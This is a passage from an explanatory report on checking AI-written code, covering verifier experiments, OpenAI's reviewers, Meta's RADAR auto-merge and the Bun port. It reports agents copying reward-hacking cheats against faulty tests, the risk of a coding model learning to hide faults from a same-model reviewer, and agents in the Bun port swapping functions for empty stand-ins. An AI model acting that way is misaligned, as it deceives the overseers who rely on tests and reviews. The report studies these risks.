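| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The main analysis compared detection rates fault by fault, because the same 46 faults recurred in every run. The same-model verifier with both phases detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. If neither method were better, a split this uneven among the 12 faults with different detection rates would occur about 0.6% of the time.

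Seven of the 11 faults came from the booking service, and the loans service showed no difference. The advantage therefore depends on a few faults in two small programs, although it isn't limited to the service that Sion and April wrote themselves.

One of the decisive faults involved idempotency keys, which stop a payment from going through twice if someone retries it. The specification ties each key to the user, but the faulty program ties it to the login session. A user who logs in again and retries could then pay twice. The builder had implemented the specification's rule correctly but never tested it, so its tests wouldn't have detected a later change that broke the rule.

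Besides having a fresh context, the verifier spent extra effort on testing, with a median of about 126,000 tokens per run for both phases, and received the deliberately broken copies. Sion and April didn't give a builder the same extra effort in its original context, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the fresh context.

Sion and April conclude that Phase A accounted for most of the detections. In the runs with both phases, they counted 27 detections by Phase A tests alone, 7 by Phase B tests alone and 186 by both. But Phase B began with the Phase A tests available. When each phase ran separately, Phase B did slightly better.

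Reading the code was also unusually safe in this experiment because the builder's programs were correct. A verifier that reads faulty code may write tests that accept the faults, as in the experiment cited in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. That is a good reason to write some tests before seeing the program, but this experiment, with its correct programs, couldn't measure the benefit.

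### Provider or ability

In this experiment, GPT-5.5, a verifier from another provider, did no better overall than the builder's own tests. It detected 13 faults less often than the same-model verifier did, detected none more often, and tied on 33.

Changing the provider also changed the verifier's ability to write tests, and GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens per run, just over half as many as the same-model verifier. With one pair of models and one builder, the experiment can't separate these differences from the effect of using another provider, so it doesn't show that doing so is a bad idea. A fairer design would have each model review both its own work and the other's.

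*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used that design on 116 contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and returned a final program instead of a verdict. The table shows the share of final programs that passed.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

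Claude was the better reviewer for both writers, although its lead on GPT-5.5's drafts was only six problems. GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse, whereas it should have improved them more than Claude did if using a reviewer from a different provider mattered most. These results suggest that a team should compare particular models on its own code instead of choosing a reviewer by provider.

Reviewers also differ in how readily they object. In Dong's study, a stronger model from the same provider as the code's author blocked far fewer faulty functions than GPT-5.6 Terra did over eight readings. It also blocked only 3.3% of correct functions, compared with 16.0% for Terra. When Dong counted every objection, not just those the reviewers considered serious enough to block the code, the stronger model caught more of the faulty functions. The difference in blocking was therefore at least partly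 due to what each model treated as serious, rather than its ability to find faults.

### Questions the specification leaves open

The verifier could also report unclear points in the specification. In Phase A, it raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, and they report that the same-model verifier found two of them in most runs: how to ignore case in non-ASCII text, and whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The builder, the verifier with only Phase B, and GPT-5.5 never raised either point.

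None of them asked whether an administrator may read other people's documents. Sion and April use this as their own example of a question left open by a rule that users can read only documents they own. A company running such a service would need an answer before an administrator had to investigate a complaint. Models may be better at questioning a phrase or value in the specification than at noticing that a whole group of users is missing.

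A person still has to resolve each ambiguity by choosing between the readings, as with the shop's voucher basket. Sion and April propose recording such questions in a "verification contract", which a person approves before any code exists. They didn't use these contracts in the experiment, and nobody answered the verifier's questions. The 91.1% figure therefore measures how often the verifier asked something, but not how useful the questions were or whether answers would have improved the software.

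Without an answer, a verifier may turn its own assumption into a test. Some tests required the documents service to accept passwords containing characters that the computer can't encode. The specification doesn't cover such passwords, but the tests looked valid because the reference program happened to accept them. These tests blocked two of the builder's programs that were otherwise correct.

### False oracles and blocked programs

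The builder's final program passed all the visible and hidden tests in all 15 runs, so the verifier never had a real fault to find. Its recall on faults that agents make is therefore unknown. The planted faults show how well its tests detect certain small errors, but an agent's own mistakes may be quite different.

The experiment could still measure how often the verifier's tests blocked correct programs. Sion and April simulated a rule that blocks a program if it fails any test. The builder's own tests never blocked a correct program, but the verifier's tests often did.

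| Verifier | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 | After correcting the testing software |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, Phase A only | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, Phase B only | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, both phases | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 4 | 0 |

Many of these blocks came from a defect in the harness, the software that ran the tests. Programmers can write one test function and run it several times with different values. The harness called every test function without values, so tests that needed them crashed on every program. These tests made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that failed on the reference.

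In one run, the builder pointed out that the verifier's tests were missing their arguments and left its program unchanged. None of the invalid objections made a final program incorrect. The defect had also hidden some useful tests. When Sion and April ran them properly, the same-model verifier's detection rate with both phases rose to 96%, compared with 85% for the builder's tests and 87% for GPT-5.5.

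After the correction, only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifier's tests were false oracles. That rate is still high for a rule that lets any failed test block a program. If each of 100 tests has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, there is about an even chance that at least one is wrong. A person could review the disputed tests, but a rule that reports only "block" doesn't show which tests are in dispute.

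Teams also have to watch for tests that are too weak. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that 38 reported weak or missing checks, while 11 reported oracles so strict that they rejected correct behavior. These counts don't measure how common the problems are.

### When agents see each other's work

A fresh context also keeps an agent from seeing bad examples. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents behave when they can read a teammate's cheating solution. The agents worked on contest problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty visible test, and had instructions not to write special cases for the tests. They could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which code that had passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted".

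In one experiment with live teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents were influenced by the label on the earlier work as well as its code. In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

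Vaid also had GPT-5.6 Luna review submissions and decide which to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly all of the 172 agents that then saw the code saw it labeled "rejected", but 59 of them still cheated. The rejected code stayed in the record, where the next agent could see how to pass the faulty test. Vaid didn't test whether deleting it would have prevented the later cheating.

The workers in that experiment used the same model as the reviewer, so they probably didn't cheat because they were unable to recognize a cheat. But special cases written for a known faulty test are among the easier faults to spot, and Vaid doesn't report how often the reviewer rejected honest work. The experiments tested whether agents copy cheats when they write code, but not whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing another reviewer approve a cheat.

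## OpenAI's automated reviewer in daily use

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviews every pull request in the company's own repositories, including the ones it wrote. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the reviewer and how engineers responded to it.

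OpenAI doesn't know how many faults its incoming changes contain, so it judges the reviewer largely by what engineers do with its comments.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI reviewer with a narrower job. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 trained to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI used those ratings to train ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could be rewarded for buggy code if the contractors missed the bug. CriticGPT received a question and an answer containing code, and attached comments to passages of the answer.

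In one example, a user wanted a Python function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name could get past the check, as `/safedir-old` would.

To get code with known faults, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors could run a critic model on the altered code and were told to check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the same code. A second model learned to predict the ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model scored highly.

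CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but made more false claims. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus favored longer critiques. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

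The answers were short pieces of code, and CriticGPT had no project to look through. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use.

### Access to the repository and a way to run code

Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the lines a change added or removed, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This made reviews fast, but they could miss faults in how the change interacts with code elsewhere. A reviewer that sees only the shop's shipping function, for example, can't tell whether the checkout passes amounts in euros or cents. With the whole repository, it can find the code that calls the function, and if it can also run the checkout, it can see what a 20-euro order is charged.

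Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code. In human evaluations of its reviews of recent open-source changes, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Further training for code review improved it again. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the first gain came from reading more code and how much from running it.

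In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that the evaluators, though experienced engineers, found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Even with her own code, she more than once thought a Codex comment was wrong and needed an hour of investigation to find that it was right.

Later work supports the case for repository access. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark of known bugs, only 46.1% of the bugs in open-source projects were visible in the changed lines. The figure was 22.8% in two large proprietary repositories, where the review agents did much worse than on the open-source projects.

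Models often miss a bug even when they open the file that contains it. Six leading models opened that file in 95.6% of their reviews, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. Only about 8% of the steps taken by the agents in the study executed code. Running code could settle a question that reading left open. For example, Claude Opus 5 installed the build tools for one project and showed that a library file was missing from the published program.

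More context can also mislead a reviewer. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a condition that didn't implement the intended behavior, because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated that behavior.

### When a comment is worth making

An engineer has to spend time checking each comment, and may waste more time or lose trust in the tool if the comment is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues weigh these costs against the benefit of catching a real fault. Let p be the probability that a comment is right, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the extra cost of a false alarm. The expected value of posting the comment is:

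p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Expanding the last term gives p × (S + F) − (V + F), so the comment is worth posting when:

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a real fault would take up 60 minutes of the team's time, the comment is worth posting when its chance of being right exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. For a fault that takes up 600 minutes, the threshold is 15/610, or about 2.5%. The next table also shows what happens if checking takes an hour, as it sometimes did for Trębacz.

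| Saving if the comment is right | Threshold with 5 minutes of checking | Threshold with 60 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Never worth posting | Never worth posting |
| 60 minutes | 21% | 100% |
| 600 minutes | 2.5% | 11% |

A review comment that saves less time than it takes to check is never worth posting, even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook. Evidence such as a failing test makes a review comment clearer and quicker to check, and so worth more.

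Under the formula, lower precision is sometimes better. If checking takes 5 minutes, a comment with a 20% chance of saving 600 minutes is worth 107 minutes on average, even though four out of five such comments would be false alarms. A reviewer that posted only comments it rated more likely right than wrong would leave it out.

OpenAI nevertheless put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall, because it expected engineers to ignore or bypass a noisy tool. That amounts to giving F a high value, since a false alarm can also make engineers ignore the next correct comment. If F were 100 minutes instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 21% to 66% for a 60-minute fault, and from 2.5% to 15% for a 600-minute fault. Teams can change the balance with their own instructions to the reviewer, which makes sense because a mistake in a payment system does more harm than one in a notebook.

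The formula also helps explain why OpenAI doesn't use the same reviewer to train its coding models. During training no engineer reads the comments, so V is close to zero, and a single false alarm does little harm. If F were one minute, the threshold for a 60-minute fault would be under 2%. A training reviewer can therefore report anything suspicious. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in daily use often has to infer the author's intention from an incomplete description.

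Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one reviewer for both jobs could make it bad at both. A coding model trained to pass an oversensitive reviewer may start writing overly cautious or stylized code. A reviewer that reports only high-confidence faults would miss many others, and training would then reward code that contains them.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A reviewer that applies a threshold doesn't report possible faults that fall below it. Suppose it finds one possible fault in each of ten changes, each with a 20% chance of being a real 60-minute fault. All ten are below the 21% threshold, so the reviewer posts no comments, but on average two of the changes are faulty. An engineer who sees no comments can't tell these changes from ones in which the reviewer found nothing.

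Yang and colleagues measured how much a change of instructions can matter by comparing two review prompts. The standard prompt in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool encourages a model to report only important findings. The other prompt asks for a more comprehensive review, ranked by severity. The table covers 500 bugs that people found only after merging the change. A bug counts as found if it was among the first ten findings.

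| Model | Bugs found, standard prompt | Bugs found, comprehensive prompt | Findings per review, standard | Findings per review, comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.6% | 70.2% | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.8% | 55.2% | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.8% | 57.8% | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.6% | 55.6% | 2.7 | 4.0 |

With the comprehensive prompt, three of the models found 6 to 7 percentage points more of the bugs at nearly the same cost. The models may have noticed some of these extra bugs under the standard prompt but left them out. They may have found others because the comprehensive prompt also encouraged them to explore further. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the additional findings were false alarms, so the table shows only the benefit of lowering the threshold.

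Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, is a more extreme case. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested it in *CR-Bench-v2* on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. LLM judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. A team that checked only the quality of its comments would not know how many defects it missed.

If 10% of incoming changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 8.1% of the faulty ones, then 9.3% of the changes it clears will still be faulty, even if it never raises a false alarm. An engineer who reads the code anyway may catch some of these, but systems such as RADAR merge some changes that no person has read.

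### Known defects in 2026

No independent study has measured the recall of OpenAI's reviewer as the company uses it. Several studies have tested other reviewers, some built on OpenAI's models, and their best results differ widely.

| Study | Known faults | Best reviewer | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 defects behind SWE-bench Verified issues | GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | 33.7% |
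| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% within five findings |
| Shen and colleagues | 55 wrong changes to Django | Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | 55% |

Pereira and colleagues' reviewers used older models, and the simpler of their two setups called the model once, giving it only the changed lines. The reviewers in the other two studies could explore the project and run code. Models also improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, while Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%. The best OpenAI model in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 57.3%.

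The lists of faults also have errors. Pereira and colleagues traced each fix back to the pull request that had last changed the repaired lines, as Yang and colleagues did for their post-merge bugs. That pull request may only have moved or tidied the faulty code. When Yang and colleagues had a model check 1,168 such matches, only 736 passed. If some of the 174 pull requests in *CR-Bench-v2* didn't introduce the defect, no reviewer could have scored 100%.

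These results measure fault detection, where a fault is something people later fixed. They don't show whether a reviewer would notice that a team had asked for the wrong thing.

### What a code change proves

OpenAI reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

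The 36% doesn't measure how often Codex makes mistakes, because some comments are wrong and the reviewer misses some faults. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for human-written pull requests. The 7-point difference in how often authors changed the code could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's work, or that people respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

An author may change code that had no fault. Adding a harmless check can take less time than arguing over whether it is needed. Codex often helps make the change, so an author may accept both the comment and the fix without verifying either. In the shop example, the reviewer might claim that the free-shipping limit should apply to the total after discounts, and the author might agree and change the function. If the shop had meant the total before discounts, the change would have introduced a fault,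 but the comment would still count as a success.

An author may also leave a real fault in place, perhaps because it is minor or they plan to fix it in another pull request. So the share of comments that lead to changes can be higher or lower than the reviewer's precision.

The largest independent data set has the same limitation. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 GitHub pull requests and counted a suggestion as useful if the developer then addressed it. By this measure, Codex had a precision of 66.1% in the month to April 20, 2026, the fifth highest of 15 tools. The five tools with the highest recall, which did not include Codex, each caught between 46.0% and 49.9% of the issues that developers addressed.

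The 66.1% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, because Zhang and colleagues excluded merged pull requests that showed no human activity after the automated review. These made up more than half of the merged pull requests, and nobody can tell whether their developers rejected the comments or never read them.

To check their measure, Zhang and colleagues had experts assess 150 comments without seeing how the developers had responded. The experts judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Developers tended to adopt more of the suggestions from tools whose comments the experts rated as more accurate (a correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools). The measure is therefore useful for ranking tools, but not for establishing that a particular comment was right. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools appear in the ranking.

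Field studies of other review bots have found mixed results. Yang and colleagues cite an industry study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites research that found developers accept only a minority of suggestions from the review bot CodeRabbit.

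OpenAI also reports that more than 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments are positive and that fewer merged pull requests now need a bug fix later. The second result would be better evidence, because it concerns faults that escaped review. But OpenAI gives no numbers for it, and its coding models and engineers' habits were changing at the same time.

### Recall and the reviewer's budget

OpenAI also tested the reviewer with less computing time, on faults in OpenAI's own code that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. Even with little computing time, GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of these faults. Trębacz and colleagues take this as evidence that checking code can require less computing than writing it, since a reviewer needs to find only one valid objection.

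A test like this overstates coverage because it includes only faults that a similar reviewer has already caught. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults and the earlier model found 40. The new model finds 36 of those 40 but only 12 of the other 60. Its recall is 90% on the known faults but 48% on all 100. The two figures would match only if the new model caught the same share of the faults that the earlier model missed, which is unlikely when related models tend to miss the same faults.

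Lists that experts compile have gaps too. Zhang and colleagues used a set of 50 pull requests with 136 labeled issues, and each new attempt to complete the list found real issues that earlier attempts had missed. At least three tools independently raised each of 41 concerns that weren't on the list. A list of bugs that escaped review can have the opposite bias, because it leaves out the easy ones that reviewers caught. That fits Claude Opus 5's results on Yang and colleagues' benchmark, where its recall was lower on the bugs that people had missed.

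In OpenAI's test, recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. This may be because an agent fixes the obvious faults before it submits a change, and the remaining ones take longer to find. Another possible reason is that the reviewer and the author are the same underlying model and have the same weaknesses. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that a team shouldn't use results on human-written code to set the budget for reviewing AI-written code.

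Shen and colleagues found that reviews can become superficial at low effort. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong Django changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, although that difference depends partly on the disputed tests in their sample. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, the model did no reasoning before its verdict. It accepted all 18 changes, six of which were wrong.

### Reviewing the same product's code

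Trębacz said that a coding model could learn to write code that avoids the reviewer's objections, and that using the same model to write and review code adds to this risk. OpenAI watches for this by tracking how often the reviewer raises issues that engineers act on, and comparing the rate for Codex's code with the rate for human-written code. So far it considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. But if Codex learned to hide faults from the reviewer, the reviewer would make no comments on those faults for engineers to act on.

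Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent had written and an AI tool had reviewed. The same product did both in 208,145 of them. The pull requests came from public GitHub projects between January 2024 and April 2026, and some may also have had a human reviewer.

Three of the four products with enough data left more comments on their own work than on other work, and the fourth, Codex, left about the same number. One might expect fewer comments if products reviewed their own work more leniently.

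| Reviewer | Average comments on other products' pull requests | Average comments on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

The differences were small or negligible for a typical pull request and came mainly from a few pull requests with many comments. The two groups also differed in size, programming language and project. More importantly, nobody knows which of these pull requests were faulty, so the counts can't show how many faults each reviewer missed.

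### How automated comments steer people

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team might treat a review without comments as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already starting to see this, although the number of faults that got through didn't yet suggest a large problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers said they often worried that over-reliance on AI led to shallower reviews. They had found helpful ways to deal with the other severe problems, such as imprecise comments, but not with this one.

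People may be reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, human reviewers now leave fewer comments per thousand changed lines, on both AI-written and other pull requests. This is only a rough measure of attention, since reviewers might also comment less because the changes have become larger or because a bot has already raised the obvious points.

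An experiment gives more direct evidence that automated comments affect where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted problems. Most of the problems concerned maintainability, and the rest were functional faults. The developers had no automated review for a third of the reviews, and started another third from a GPT-4 review that they could edit. For the rest, they received a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers presented as an automated review.

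Developers who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of its issues on average. Their final reviews listed more issues than those of developers who worked without one (11.8 against 7.7), but the extra issues were mostly minor. Both groups' reviews included a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4's own reviews included 42% of these problems on average, and the developers who started from them added few others.

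Together, the unaided developers also commented on more of the code: 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. Developers who received the same automated review tended to comment on the same places, so a second human reviewer would have added less that was new.

Even developers given the complete list of planted problems saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This effort is V in OpenAI's formula, and it is required even when every comment is right. But these developers kept nearly everything on the list and so reported nearly all the planted problems. Their reports depended heavily on what the automated review had found.

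McAleese and colleagues saw similar behavior when contractors edited CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept or deleted comments but less often added their own. They still wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors without help, probably because CriticGPT had already found more of the bugs than they would have found on their own.

Nobody appears to have repeated Tufano and colleagues' experiment with a current automated reviewer. A better one would point people to more real faults, but might also make them less likely to look for others. When Yang and colleagues estimated how many bugs people and Claude Opus 5 would catch together, they counted bugs that people had found without seeing Claude's comments. If those people had read the comments first, they might have overlooked some of the bugs that Claude missed, which would have lowered the combined total. Tufano and colleagues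 suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own comments.

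## Changes merged without a person reading them: RADAR and Bun

Having people write their own review before they see the automated one requires that they have time to write it. At Meta, reviewers had that time less often as AI agents wrote more code. The company now uses RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to review some changes and merge them without any person reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR works and reports on more than 535,000 reviews.

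RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. By contrast, in May 2026 the developers of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, replaced the program's core with about a million lines of AI-written code. That is far more than anyone could have read in the 11 days it took to write.

### More code than people can review

Meta calls a proposed change a "diff" and calls merging it "landing". Over one year, significant lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise in diffs to AI agents. If both increases apply to the same developers, each now produces about three times as much code as a year earlier.

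The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, though the paper doesn't give the figures. Some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

### One diff's path through RADAR

Many of the AI-written diffs that reach RADAR come from RACER, a Meta tool for routine jobs such as deleting unused code. RACER works from runbooks, which are prepared prompts that each cover one type of change. It edits the code in an isolated environment, runs some checks and submits a diff.

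RADAR first checks the runbook's record over the past 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures in Meta's live services). People must have rejected or reverted (undone) few of its diffs, and enough must have landed for the record to be informative. RADAR also limits how many diffs it lands from each runbook per day.

RADAR then applies fixed rules, which send the diff to a person if it touches open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law, or code that needs additional reviews.

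A machine-learning model then scores how likely the diff is to cause a problem such as a production incident. If the runbook is on an approved list, the diff has to be among the safest 50%. The limit is the safest 20% for other AI sources and normally the safest 5% for diffs written by people. Organizations within Meta can set their own limits, and one effectively skips the score for AI-written diffs.

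If the score is low enough, an LLM reviewer reads the code. It sorts each part of the diff into safe categories, such as removing unused code or adding log messages, and looks for risks such as logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. It approves the diff only if it finds no risks and rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often such verdicts are right. In this example, the reviewer could give a high confidence rating and still miss that another program looks up the deleted function by name while running.

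After the remaining automated checks, the diff waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it, and then it lands. Meta releases new code in stages and monitors it, so engineers have a chance to undo a bad change before it reaches everyone.

Some automated diffs skip the LLM reviewer. If a program always makes the same edit, such as replacing an old function name with a new one, engineers can approve the program once and let all its diffs land.

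### What RADAR leaves to people

RADAR permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that changes to test infrastructure don't land without human oversight. This is sensible because a bad change to the tests can affect the checks on every later diff.

Filtering by name is crude, though. The LLM reviewer treats adding or updating tests as safe, so a runbook with a different name might still change a test's expected result and make correct code fail.

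The reviewer also has to confirm that a diff doesn't change business logic that needs human judgment, so RADAR mostly avoids having to judge whether the requirement was right. When an agent deletes unused code, the software should behave as before, so nobody has to ask users what they want. A diff that changes the shop's free-shipping rule should go to a person, provided the reviewer recognizes it as business logic.

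### Why the low incident rate is hard to interpret

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. Its diffs had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the production incident rate. These differences are too large to be chance, but they don't show that automated review is better than human review, because RADAR handles only diffs that were already likely to be safe.

The risk score alone could explain much of the difference. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of diffs include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% include the remaining 40%, so the riskiest diffs cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest. RADAR also requires runbooks to have a clean record and excludes complicated changes, which should widen the gap.

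RADAR's diffs could even look much safer if automated review were worse than human review. The rates in this table are invented.

| Diffs | Incidents per 10,000 with human review | Incidents per 10,000 with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Those RADAR accepts | 1 | 2 |
| All others | 100 | Not used |

RADAR's diffs would cause 2 incidents per 10,000 and the others 100, which matches the reported ratio of one fiftieth. Yet automated review would have doubled the number of incidents among the diffs it handled.

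The denominator is also a problem because Adams and colleagues count reverts and incidents out of all the diffs RADAR reviewed. RADAR landed only 62% of those, and a diff that never lands can't cause an incident. Some of the rest may have landed after human review. If none did, and the comparison group includes only landed diffs, RADAR's revert rate would be about 54% of the other diffs' rate instead of a third, and its incident rate would be about one thirty-first of theirs.

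A footnote may be more informative than either ratio. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Their conclusion concerns the same diffs, so it avoids the selection problem. But they judged after the fact, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. Engineers may also have fixed other faults without declaring an incident.

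To compare the two kinds of review fairly, Meta could randomly send people half of the diffs that pass all of RADAR's checks. It could then compare reverts, incidents and later bug fixes in the two groups. Incidents are rare, so Meta would need about 235,000 diffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the invented rates of 1 and 2 per 10,000. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 diffs in a day, so it could supply enough in about a month. But people would have to review 235,000 of them, and Meta built RADAR because it didn't have enough reviewers.

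An easier option would be to compare diffs just below and just above the risk threshold. If the limit is the safest 50%, a diff at the 49th percentile of risk is about as risky as one at the 51st, but only the first can land automatically. A jump in incidents at the threshold would suggest that the type of review matters, at least for diffs near it.

### Loosening the risk threshold

Meta moved the threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. RADAR's approval rate afterward was 60.31%. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, so it isn't clear how much difference the change made.

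They conclude that safety remained stable, but their evidence is again the one-third and one-fiftieth ratios for all 535,000 diffs. These ratios combine diffs from before and after the change, so they could hide a rise in incidents. The change also moved some fairly safe diffs out of the comparison group, leaving people to review a riskier set. That would raise the incident rate of that group and make RADAR look relatively safer, even if its own rate had gone up.

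The most useful figures would be incident rates for diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles before the change, when people reviewed them, and after it. Adams and colleagues note that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time, so a difference between the two rates might not be due to this change alone.

The speed figures have similar problems. The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure probably means that human-reviewed diffs took more than four times as long to close. Median review time was 35% lower, but people would probably have reviewed many of these simple diffs faster than average too.

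### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. They kept finding bugs in which Bun used memory after freeing it or never freed it at all. The compiler for Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before the program can run.

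*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the account also advertises the company's product, but it is unusually open about what went wrong.

On May 5, two days into the work, Sumner played down the project in an online discussion. According to heise's *AI Porting*, he wrote, "There's a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely." Nine days later the code was in Bun's main branch. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers about a year.

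The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. A person would have had to read more than one line per second, day and night, to get through them all in 11 days. The project therefore relied on several partial checks.

| Check | What it covered | Examples of what it found |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Whether the new code followed the language's rules | About 16,000 errors |
| Existing tests | Whether the new program behaved as Bun's test suite expected | Failures in 972 test files |
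| Reviewing agents | Whether each change contained bugs or departed from the Zig code and the translation guide | Memory that the program would have freed twice |
| Sumner | The agents' methods, the reviewers' work and much of the code, but not all of it | Functions that agents had replaced with empty stand-ins |

#### The tests

Bun already had a large test suite, which ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. The developers had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version as well as the Zig version. The agents worked until all the tests passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that they had really run.

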